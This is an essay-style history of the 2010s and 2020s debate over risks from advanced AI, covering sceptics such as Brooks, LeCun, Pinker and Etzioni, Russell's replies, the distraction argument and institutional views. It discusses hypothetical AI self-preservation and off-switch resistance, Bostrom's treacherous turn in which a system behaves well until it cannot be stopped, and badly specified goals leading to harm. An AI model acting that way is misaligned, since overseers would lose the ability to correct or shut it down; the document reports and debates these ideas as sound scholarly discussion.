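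This answers Ng's objection about timing. It is a weaker answer to his doubt that the work could be "productive", since part of his complaint was that he would not know what to do. The best reply to that is a result people can already get, such as Russell's argument that an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone, which required no superintelligent machine. It is harder to say whether such results will still apply to the machines that people eventually build, and Ng may have been right to doubt that.

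### Why forecasts go wrong

Brooks told Ford that his date for AGI, the year 2200, was only a guess. He was more interested in why other people expected it sooner. His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) listed the mistakes he thought they were making.

One mistake was to judge a machine's competence from its performance, as we do with people. If a stranger tells us a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. In 2017 a program could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge. Words like "learn" and "play" encourage the mistake, because each covers a wide range of human abilities but researchers use it for a narrow part of one.

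Another error, Brooks thought, was to assume that fast growth continues. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes. But 160 was enough for any reasonable music collection, customers stopped asking for more, and the top iPhone of 2017 had 256. Brooks thought people were making the same error about AI. In his view the success of deep learning was an isolated event, 30 years in the making, and no law governs how often such events happen.

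He also thought that people underestimate how long a working demonstration takes to become a product. A van drove itself along 20 kilometres of German motorway in 1987, and three decades later nobody had deployed driverless cars. Brooks (2018) later published dated forecasts of his own in *My Dated Predictions*, so readers can check them.

These are good reasons to distrust a confident forecast that advanced AI is near, but they give less support to a confident forecast that it is far off. If nobody saw deep learning coming, nobody could rule out another surprise within ten years. Brooks thought people were probably underestimating AI's effects in the long run. Some of his examples dated quickly. He wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, but that stopped being true within a few years.

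Most of this is about how soon AGI will arrive, and Bostrom and Russell could reply that their argument doesn't specify a date. One item on the list goes further. When Brooks debated whether to fear AGI, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, and he objected that this was not an argument. Because nobody knows how such a machine would work, he said, nobody knows its limits, and believers can give it any power they like. This is a fair complaint about some accounts of the intelligence explosion. But Russell's argument applies to much less powerful machines, since a robot that fetches coffee only has to understand what its off switch does.

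### Where a wish for power comes from

LeCun thought people who feared an AI takeover were confusing intelligence with ambition. He told Ford that the desire to take over the world is "correlated with testosterone", not with intelligence, and cited American politics as evidence.

The most quoted version of the argument comes from Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He accused people who imagine AI disasters of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that humans happen to have a drive to dominate alongside their intelligence because natural selection made our ancestors compete for food and mates. Engineers design machines for other purposes and have no reason to include that drive. Someone who accepts this argument can reject the danger and still believe that superhuman AI is possible, or even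 near.

Russell replied that a machine would acquire drives such as self-preservation anyway, as instrumental goals. Pinker knew this reply and thought it fallacious. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet. A bee that stings someone dies, because evolution has shaped bees to protect the colony rather than themselves.

Neither example quite works. A phone can't plan, so it can't work out that water damage would stop it from taking calls. The bee fits Russell's argument fairly well, since it gives up its life when that serves the colony and otherwise avoids danger. Pinker did refute the claim that every complex system must protect itself, but not Bostrom's more qualified version. Russell came close to making the stronger claim when he wrote that machines would acquire such drives from "any objective we do build in".

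Pinker had a stronger argument about animals. Russell and Bostrom both often pointed out that the future of apes depends on what people decide. Pinker objected that such comparisons assume machines will compete with us. Apes are in trouble because people want their forests, but the two sides disagree about whether a machine would want anything that people need.

Russell called the idea that AI would want to dominate people a straw man, and said he knew of no serious thinker who expected it. But newspapers had illustrated the subject with Terminators for years, so many readers probably did expect it, and Pinker and LeCun were right to correct them. Their argument doesn't address the risk from a machine that has no ambition but has been given the wrong instructions.

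### Intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy, first in an article for *Wired* in December 2014 and again at the end of his interview with Ford. AlphaGo has high intelligence but almost no autonomy, since it plays brilliant Go but won't start another game until somebody pushes a button. A computer virus can have little intelligence and still spread by itself. He thought that many worries about AI were really worries about autonomy, and that society could choose how much autonomy to give AI systems.

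Etzioni agreed that "it's often the autonomy that is the scary part", and he worried about autonomous weapons. But he denied that a machine becomes more dangerous simply by becoming more intelligent.

In 2019 Russell quoted Etzioni twice and gave reasonable answers to both points, but he did not address this argument, which is stronger. Etzioni had suggested that people fear AI out of ignorance, as weavers had feared mechanical looms. Russell replied that Turing and Wiener were among those who had raised concerns. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget the benefits. Russell replied that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks, and he pointed to what Chernobyl did to the nuclear industry.

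A point Russell later made to Pinker about war is a better reply. He said that American forces in the first Gulf War made decisions too quickly for the Iraqi army to respond, and that armies directed by AI would be faster still. A country that makes its machines wait for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Companies face a milder version of the same pressure, because an assistant that finishes the job without asking is worth more to its owner. People can limit AI's autonomy only if rivals agree to limit it together. Etzioni's virus is a discouraging example, because one person decided to give it autonomy and nobody else had a say.

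His distinction still exposes a gap in the simpler versions of the argument for concern. Making a system better at answering questions does not give it a goal in the world or any means of pursuing one. Someone has to supply both, and it is fair to ask who would do so and why.

### Correcting the machines along the way

Rana el Kaliouby ran Affectiva, a company whose software reads emotions from faces and voices. She told Ford that talk of robots taking over "takes away our agency as humans". She said that people design these systems and decide how to deploy them, and that "we can turn the switch off".

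Affectiva had made such a decision in 2011. Although it was short of money, it turned down funding from the investment arm of a security agency, which was interested in using the technology for surveillance. That shows a developer can refuse, but the agency can still go to another developer. Russell usually answered the argument about the switch by saying that a superintelligent system would have thought of it first. LeCun, Brooks and Pinker all made versions of her point about design and deployment, which needs a separate answer.

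When Ford put Bostrom's argument to him, LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build AGI would begin by telling it to make as many paperclips as possible. He also thought they would not have to write down its values in advance. Children are born with a few drives and learn most of their values from other people, and LeCun saw no reason why engineers could not train machines the same way. He admitted there were issues, but compared worrying about them at that stage to worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine, which was the much harder problem.

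LeCun also expected to have time. He "absolutely" did not believe that a machine could go from the level of a rat to far beyond human intelligence within weeks, because every physical process runs into friction and eventually exhausts its resources. If someone did build a dangerous general AI, he thought others could build a specialised one to destroy it, much as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person.

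LeCun's analogies to raising children and making cars safer both leave out something important. Parents begin with a child who already shares most of their emotions, and they stay stronger than the child for many years. Manufacturers improved the poor brakes on early cars after people died, but that approach works only if each failure is small enough to learn from.

Brooks argued that the early failures would be small. Long before anyone builds a machine that wants to get rid of us, he wrote, there will be less intelligent ones that are merely belligerent, and before those, grumpy, annoying and arrogant ones. He expected people to adjust the machines and their own surroundings along the way. Etzioni likewise expected early warnings, or "canaries in the coal mine", such as a program that can learn from a single example or a robot that can build a copy of itself. Yudkowsky had denied that any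 such event would persuade everyone.

Brooks had no faith in the mathematical proofs of safety that Russell hoped for. He wrote that large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers, and that people had lived alongside horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them. He was probably right that such proofs are difficult, but the comparison with horses is limited because horses are stronger than people, not better at planning.

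He also thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered, rightly, that it could understand the trouble and cause it anyway, because its goals left out what people were losing. Pinker, following Hume, accepted the same distinction between intelligence and goals.

Pinker trusted ordinary engineering. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, he argued. Designers also put in brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. He said that anyone who gave an untested system one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure would be an idiot, and so would a system that pursued the goal regardless of everything else.

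Russell answered that adding goals doesn't solve the problem. A machine with a thousand goals still has to rank possible futures, and its designers will have left out a million other things that people care about. Nobody lists the colour of the sky as a human value, because nobody is proposing to change it, but plenty of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. Testing has limits too. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a flaw that made it give wrong answers.

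Russell also told Pinker about an exchange on Facebook in which LeCun had said that only a very foolish developer would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. When Russell asked about systems that maximise clicks, LeCun said Facebook had given that up years ago. Russell asked why, and LeCun replied that it was the incorrect objective. This is only Russell's account, and it supports both men's arguments, since Facebook did deploy the wrong objective worldwide but also noticed and changed it.

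Pinker also objected to how some people calculate the risk. If extinction is infinitely bad, then even a minute chance of it seems to justify any expense, and by that reasoning, he argued, we should be preparing for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would be so relaxed if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. The reply is fair, because Pinker's objection applies to people who rely on tiny probabilities, and Russell did not.

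In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either make the technology safe or put strong restrictions on it. Brooks expected something similar, but Russell thought people correct their mistakes because somebody has insisted on describing the failures in advance, as nuclear engineers do. Pinker favoured anticipating failures, but he thought extinction scenarios were too remote from real engineering to be part of that work.

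The sceptics' strongest argument depends on machines failing visibly while people can still fix them. It would not hold in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until nobody can stop it. In the 2010s, neither side had much evidence about whether real systems would behave this way.

### What the sceptics disagreed about

The Stanford panel doubted that superhuman robots were possible, while LeCun told Ford there was "no question" that AGI was inevitable, though he thought it might take 50 or 100 years. Russell, who considered himself more conservative about dates than most experts, was reasonably confident in 2020 that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century. LeCun and Russell therefore barely disagreed about timing, and both gave much shorter estimates than Ng's hundreds or thousands of years.

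The sceptics disagreed even about driverless cars. The panel that included Brooks and Etzioni wrote in 2016 that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace. Brooks wrote a year later that it would take decades, and in 2018 Etzioni said a driverless taxi service in Manhattan was 10 to 20 years away.

The skeptics also had different machines in mind. Brooks had gone into AI to build agents that "operate much like beings in the world", and he expected an AGI to have long-term goals and a sense of continuity from day to day. LeCun spoke of giving machines "intrinsic motivations" so that they would behave properly around people. Pinker preferred tools that solve specific problems, and Etzioni wanted society to control how much a system could do unprompted. If Brooks was right about what general intelligence involves, people can't build it without giving it autonomy.

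They also disagreed about whether anyone should be studying the problem. Brooks called the idea that technology might develop in this way "just plain dumb". Etzioni thought it was "great for a small number of philosophers and mathematicians" to consider the threat, though he doubted that they could do much about it yet. According to one listener's summary in the 2015 forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI"), LeCun agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, and thought that until then people should discuss them but not act.

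## The view that other dangers come first

Many researchers did not object to research on the long-term risk from advanced AI, but thought other dangers deserved most of the attention. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both held this view in 2018, though both later abandoned it. The view fit neither of the two camps that newspapers tended to describe, one that feared advanced AI and one that mocked the fear. The New York Times, for example, built its 2018 account around a feud between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

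### Bengio's priorities

When Ford raised the warnings from Musk and Hawking, Bengio answered, "I'm not concerned about these things". He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but he called the scenarios science fiction and said they did not fit the way researchers were building AI. He said things might be different in a few decades, but he had no idea. He also suspected that the fears were "detracting from some of the most pressing issues".

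Bengio had campaigned hardest against autonomous weapons. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a Korean university that seemed to be heading towards research on them, and he said KAIST was now promising to avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He objected to such weapons, and to machines replacing judges, because machines do not understand right and wrong. Ford suggested that a robot guard could let itself be shot before it fired, and need not be racist. Bengio allowed that this might be true one day, but for the present he preferred an imperfect human judge to a machine "that doesn't understand what it's doing".

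Bengio also worried about political manipulation. Reporters had recently revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook data to target voters, and he thought AI would make such targeting more accurate and more dangerous to democracy. He was also concerned that biased data would reinforce discrimination, and that a government could use existing face recognition to build "a Big Brother society in just a few years". He wanted governments to act because he did not trust companies to deal with such problems by themselves.

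On jobs, he thought talk of a new Industrial Revolution was not overhyped. He believed engineers could transform the economy with existing ideas even if basic research stopped tomorrow, and he was unsure only whether this would take one decade or three. He repeated LeCun's remark that people in the 19th century could have avoided much misery if they had foreseen industrialisation and built a safety net early. So he wanted governments to start basic income trials at once.

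Russell argued for an early start on superintelligence in the same way. Bengio accepted the argument about unemployment because he could already see the technology that would cause it, but he could not see the technology that would produce a superintelligence. That is a reason to put jobs first, but it does not show that early work on superintelligence would be wasted, and Bengio did not say it would be.

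### Hinton's two bigger threats

Hinton took human extinction more seriously than Bengio did, but he expected it to come from something other than AI. Ford asked him when a machine might pass a two-hour Turing test, holding a wide-ranging conversation as well as a person could. Hinton put it "somewhere between 10 and 100 years" away and saw a very small chance that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He also saw "a big probability" that something other than AI would wipe out humanity within the century.

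He named two existential threats that he considered much bigger than AI: global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that is extremely contagious, extremely lethal and slow to cause symptoms. He said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

Hinton held this view partly because he did not expect anyone to build a single all-purpose machine like Commander Data in *Star Trek*. He thought neural networks would become much better than people at some things, such as reading medical scans, but remain much worse at reasoning about them. He expected very advanced AI to be a community of systems that learn from one another, because he thought no single system could take in enough data. Ford pointed out that Demis Hassabis was trying to build the kind of all-purpose system Hinton doubted. Hinton, a vice president at Google,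 which owned Hassabis's laboratory, replied that he and Hassabis had "different predictions about the future".

Hinton's ranking is not enough to decide where more money or researchers should go, because that also depends on how many people already work on each threat and what one more could achieve. Governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for half a century, whereas Bostrom told Ford that AI safety was growing quickly but was "still a very small field". The threats also overlap, since an AI that knew enough molecular biology could make Hinton's graduate student more dangerous even if it remained under human control.

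On the nearer dangers, Hinton wanted countries to treat autonomous weapons as they treat chemical weapons. He did not expect the research to stop. Countries had never stopped developing nerve agents either, he said, but international agreements had kept them from being common on battlefields. He thought Cambridge Analytica had done a lot of damage. In his view, whether automation turned out well would depend entirely on how societies shared the gains.

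### People already harmed

Most of the dangers Bengio and Hinton listed were still to come. Other researchers studied software that police, courts and employers were already using, and some of them resented the attention extinction was getting.

In June 2016, the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* by Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft Research. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this hand-wringing a distraction from the sexism and racism that companies were building into the systems that classify people and choose which advertisements they see.

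That October she and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the case to scientists in the journal *Nature* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, and they thought the field had no agreed way to measure how these systems affect people over time. They cited a 2013 study of Google searches, in which first names common among black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software used by American judges wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In Chicago, an algorithm that picked out people likely to be involved in shootings had brought more police attention to those people without reducing crime.

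Their most instructive example was a hospital program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in general, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the program's training records rarely listed them as having needed further care. Somebody had to know the hospital's rules as well as the software to find the cause.

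Crawford and Calo used this case to argue for studying AI together with the institutions around it. The case is also a small example of Russell's problem, because the program learned what the records contained rather than what the doctors wanted. A way to catch such errors would help with both Crawford and Calo's concern and Russell's.

The two called thought experiments valuable but said that the robot apocalypse and the driverless car that must choose whom to kill had dominated public debate. The driverless car dilemma does little to help a city decide whether to put its money into driverless cars or public transport. They also criticised ethical design methods that assume someone will build the system, since these can't help anyone decide against building it. They asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on studying AI's effects on society.

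In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) added surveillance and work to the list. He wrote that American courts might allow police to search everyone's data with AI, on the theory that no human sees anything until the machine finds evidence of a crime. He asked whether people would want to live under perfect enforcement of every law, even if the machine made no mistakes. He also expected automation to strain public finances, because governments depend on income tax and robots don't pay it.

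In the 2017 TED talk *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that people should fear most "how the people in power will use artificial intelligence to control us". Tufekci said that robots running amok "might be something to consider", but considered them a distant threat.

Her point is a serious problem for anyone who thinks controlling AI is the whole task. A machine that did exactly what its owner wanted would be safe by Russell's standard from the owner's point of view, but it would also be an excellent tool for a dictator. Ford raised a similar worry with Bostrom, who answered that people must solve the technical problem first to "get the opportunity to squabble over whose values" a machine should follow. That is a fair reply about superintelligence, but it doesn't help people whom a company or government is already manipulating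 with software that works as intended.

### Whether attention is limited

Calo did not think AI threatened humanity in the foreseeable future. He found the paperclip story implausible because it required a machine primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit everyone on Earth. (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a direct answer to this objection.) But he thought the best argument against dwelling on the subject was that policymakers who focused on a remote threat would neglect urgent ones, and funders might stop paying for research on the urgent ones. He accepted that any risk to humanity deserved some thought, and said that deciding how much was itself a hard policy question.

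The argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. This is an empirical claim, and its truth does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone.

The assumption that attention to extinction takes time and money from AI's other harms is plainly true in some cases. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings on extinction has ten fewer to hold on policing. The assumption is doubtful in other cases. Musk's $10 million for safety research took money from the study of courtroom software only if he, or someone else with a claim on the money, would otherwise have spent it there. News about extinction might also displace news unrelated to AI, or interest people in AI who then learn about its other harms.

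The argument intensified in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, favoured a "joined-up approach" and asked in his reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

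Calo took up the same question in an essay that year, which The Wire Science also carried. He wrote that people could in theory attend to both, but "in practice, money and attention are finite". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Blake Richards and three colleagues, argued that a whole society can end up focused on one thing because people take cues from one another about what matters. It also argued that researchers who work on present problems will reduce the risk of extinction even if no one makes extinction a priority.

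Calo also complained that doomsaying was "great marketing", because a business that hears AI could end the world will conclude that it needs AI, and a government will conclude that it must not let China develop it first. This complaint does not depend on attention being limited. A reader commented under the essay that the people giving the warnings might simply believe them, and that developing less AI would also reduce the other harms on Calo's list. The second point is true of a pause or a slowdown, but not of research that makes powerful systems safer so that companies can sell them.

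### Tests of the distraction argument

For years people on both sides asserted their answer without testing it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

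The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, they led people to rate AI as slightly more capable of causing these harms. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Whichever stories they had read, participants considered the immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

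This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightening story about the future makes the public forget present dangers. It is much weaker evidence about Crawford and Calo's claim, which concerned researchers, funders and officials. A person can rate two dangers as equally serious without lowering either rating, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise concludes that the effects on institutions remain an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms harder to see.

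In 2023, institutions differed in how much attention they gave to AI's present harms and to catastrophic dangers. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of warnings about extinction, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that week, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one was about matters like democracy and civil rights. Nobody can say what the order, the foundations' funding or the summit would have looked like without the warnings.

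The distraction argument also influenced politicians. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

Warnings about extinction may not attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, found that such messages had not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Researchers do not seem preoccupied with extinction either. In a survey that Karanam described in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), only about 3 per cent named it as their main worry.

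### The position in 2026

By the mid-2020s some critics who had concentrated on present harms were writing about the longer term. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*, which covered AI in the present and near future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as "akin to a separate species". The response was so large that they changed the newsletter's name and subject. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they would now write mainly about AI's medium-term future.

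Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the position its current form in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They place people on a chart according to how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, meaning the habits, laws and organisations that slow its effects.

Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same quadrant, because these critics also treat capability as decisive and so focus on slowing it down. Their opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they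 say are safer than human drivers, as an example.

Kapoor and his co-authors want more people to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Enthusiasts overlook the trials, while defenders of the status quo mention them and stop there. Kapoor and his co-authors would also ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

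They apply the same thinking to danger. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so it is not enough for one developer to make its own model behave well. They see alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as only one of several defences. The most neglected, they say, is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience also reduces the need to choose between addressing present and future dangers, because it can help with both. For example, a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better protected against criminals today and any future rogue AI.

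This position is stronger than Bengio's in 2018, which relied on what AI could not yet do and so weakened with each advance. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and rely instead on how slowly people and organisations change. Their argument is weakest when a system acts without permission, because bottlenecks work best when people are deciding whether to adopt a technology. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system, but Russell and Bostrom were worried about systems that would not wait for such a decision. Such a system would still need money, computers and human help, and institutions could deny it some of these only if they noticed in time.

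The position also depends on AI not suddenly taking over its own development. Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" something like that happens. He thought people should take the possibility seriously. Most tests of this possibility use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues instead asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

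## How views divided among universities, companies and governments

Among the famous figures of the 2010s, where people worked was a poor guide to what they believed about the risk. People on both sides still attributed their opponents' views to self-interest. Some critics of the warnings thought Musk was promoting himself, and some critics of the sceptics thought companies and researchers were protecting their profits and grants. The weak link between employer and opinion suggests that neither explanation was generally right. Views were more uniform among official bodies in Washington and London, which gave the risk low priority.

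### The exchange of July 2017

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said robots would do everything better than people, himself included, but he was more worried that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He said regulators usually arrive years after the first disasters, which would be too late with AI.

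Musk wanted regulation because of competition. He argued that a company whose rival is building AI has to build it too or be crushed, and that its shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. In his view, only a regulator could make every team slow down at once. Some of the governors doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk told them the first step was for government to gain "insight" into the research, as WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reported. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), published the same day, described this as a call for "swift and decisive government intervention".

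Zuckerberg responded eight days later, during a live broadcast. In reply to a viewer's question, he said he was really optimistic about AI and didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He added, "I actually think it is pretty irresponsible." He did not name Musk in the remark, which AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) quotes in full.

On 25 July Musk wrote on Twitter, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." Another user asked him for a well-written blog post with strong arguments that might win over sceptics. Musk answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). That evening Zuckerberg posted about what AI could do for health care and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a Facebook AI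 paper had just won an award.

Musk had told the governors that regulators should make companies "really pause and make sure this is safe", but he took a milder position on a Tesla earnings call on 2 August. He said that insight was different from oversight, that government should understand the technology before deciding on rules, and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks from the call in full.

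Musk had argued to the governors that a very capable machine could be dangerous. He told them a story similar to one he had used in a Werner Herzog documentary, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017). In the documentary, he imagined an AI whose only goal was to maximise the value of an investment portfolio. It might bet against consumer companies, buy defence stocks and start a war. This is an example of Russell's badly specified goal. Zuckerberg did not answer the argument and mostly talked about AI's benefits, which Musk did not deny.

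Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed about the dangers of AI even though, as Vanian pointed out, both their companies depended on it, Facebook for its recommendations and Tesla for its self-driving cars. A financial stake in AI therefore did not always lead people to dismiss its dangers. The dispute also did not pit business against the universities. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that he and others had tried without success to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI".

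### Founders who warned and built

Musk had also helped to found OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology he feared. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to earn a profit. It set up a profit-making arm in 2019. Musk argued that making the technology open would prevent any one company from controlling it. His co-founder Sam Altman had written earlier in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

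DeepMind had started on the same project five years earlier, when AI was so unfashionable that the company's founders struggled to raise money. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, told Ford in 2018 that the company had always been about "delivering AGI and using it for the benefit of the world". Hassabis got Google to agree to an ethics board for DeepMind's technology when it bought the company. Ford noted that Bostrom was on DeepMind's advisory board.

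Hassabis described himself as "in the middle". He accepted that Bostrom's worries about control and badly set goals raised real technical questions, and he wanted much more research on them. But he thought such research had only just become possible. Five years earlier, he said, nobody had a system interesting enough to experiment on, so "you might as well have been talking about philosophy". Now engineers could take such systems apart and learn how they worked. He expected most of them to stop being "black boxes" within a decade, and many of the fears of people "not working at the coalface" to go away after that.

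His confidence, like Brooks's, depended on engineers learning from real machines while those machines were still manageable. The decade he allowed has less than two years left, and researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside the largest models. But he also said, as Russell had been saying, that some of the long-term problems were so hard that people should work on them well before they needed the answers.

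Hassabis said he would be quite pessimistic about the world if AI were not coming, because he could not see where else people would find the resources or the coordination to deal with climate change or Alzheimer's disease. This is a serious reason to build AI despite the risks, since a complete risk assessment must include what people would lose without it. It supports building AI eventually, but does little to settle how fast to go. OpenAI's founders could add that if somebody was going to build AGI anyway, it had better be somebody careful. But by acting on that reasoning, they added another competitor to the race Musk described to the governors.

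Views differed within large companies. At Google, Hassabis wanted more work on control, while Hinton, a vice president, told people to worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses instead. Co-founder Larry Page, according to WNCW, saw AI as a possible force for good and did not share Musk's fears. At Microsoft, Gates was concerned about superintelligence, but Horvitz was not. At Facebook, Zuckerberg and LeCun agreed, but Zuckerberg had hired LeCun, so their views were hardly independent.

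### Universities

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for the field, set up a panel to consider AI's long-term effects, including the possible loss of human control. The panel, whose 25 members included Etzioni and Ng, produced something close to an official statement of academic scepticism.

The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would occur. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panel also wanted more research on how to verify what complex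 systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely it was. It is odd to suggest telling the public that these outcomes are unlikely before doing the research that would show it.

Part of the reassurance came from AI's slow progress. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's pace "somewhat disappointing". That reassurance was reasonable in 2009 but became much weaker a few years later, once deep learning began to work.

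AAAI still held its 2009 view in 2016, when it told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Stanford's AI100 panel reported the same year that it saw no race of superhuman robots on the horizon. Nearly a third of the Stanford panel (Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe) had also sat on AAAI's 2009 panel, so its report was not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier view.

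Meanwhile other academics were founding centres to study the danger. Bostrom's institute was at Oxford. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up CSER at Cambridge in 2012, and Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Price liked to cite the statistician I. J. Good, who had proposed the intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's enormous effect might be harmful.

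The writer Ted Chiang had treated fear of AI as a product of Silicon Valley. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the idea came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before the tycoons did. That order of events is right, and Wiener and Good raised the concern even earlier. But technology entrepreneurs soon began funding the work, Tallinn at Cambridge and Musk through $10 million in grants, so by the late 2010s the academic work was not wholly independent of the industry.

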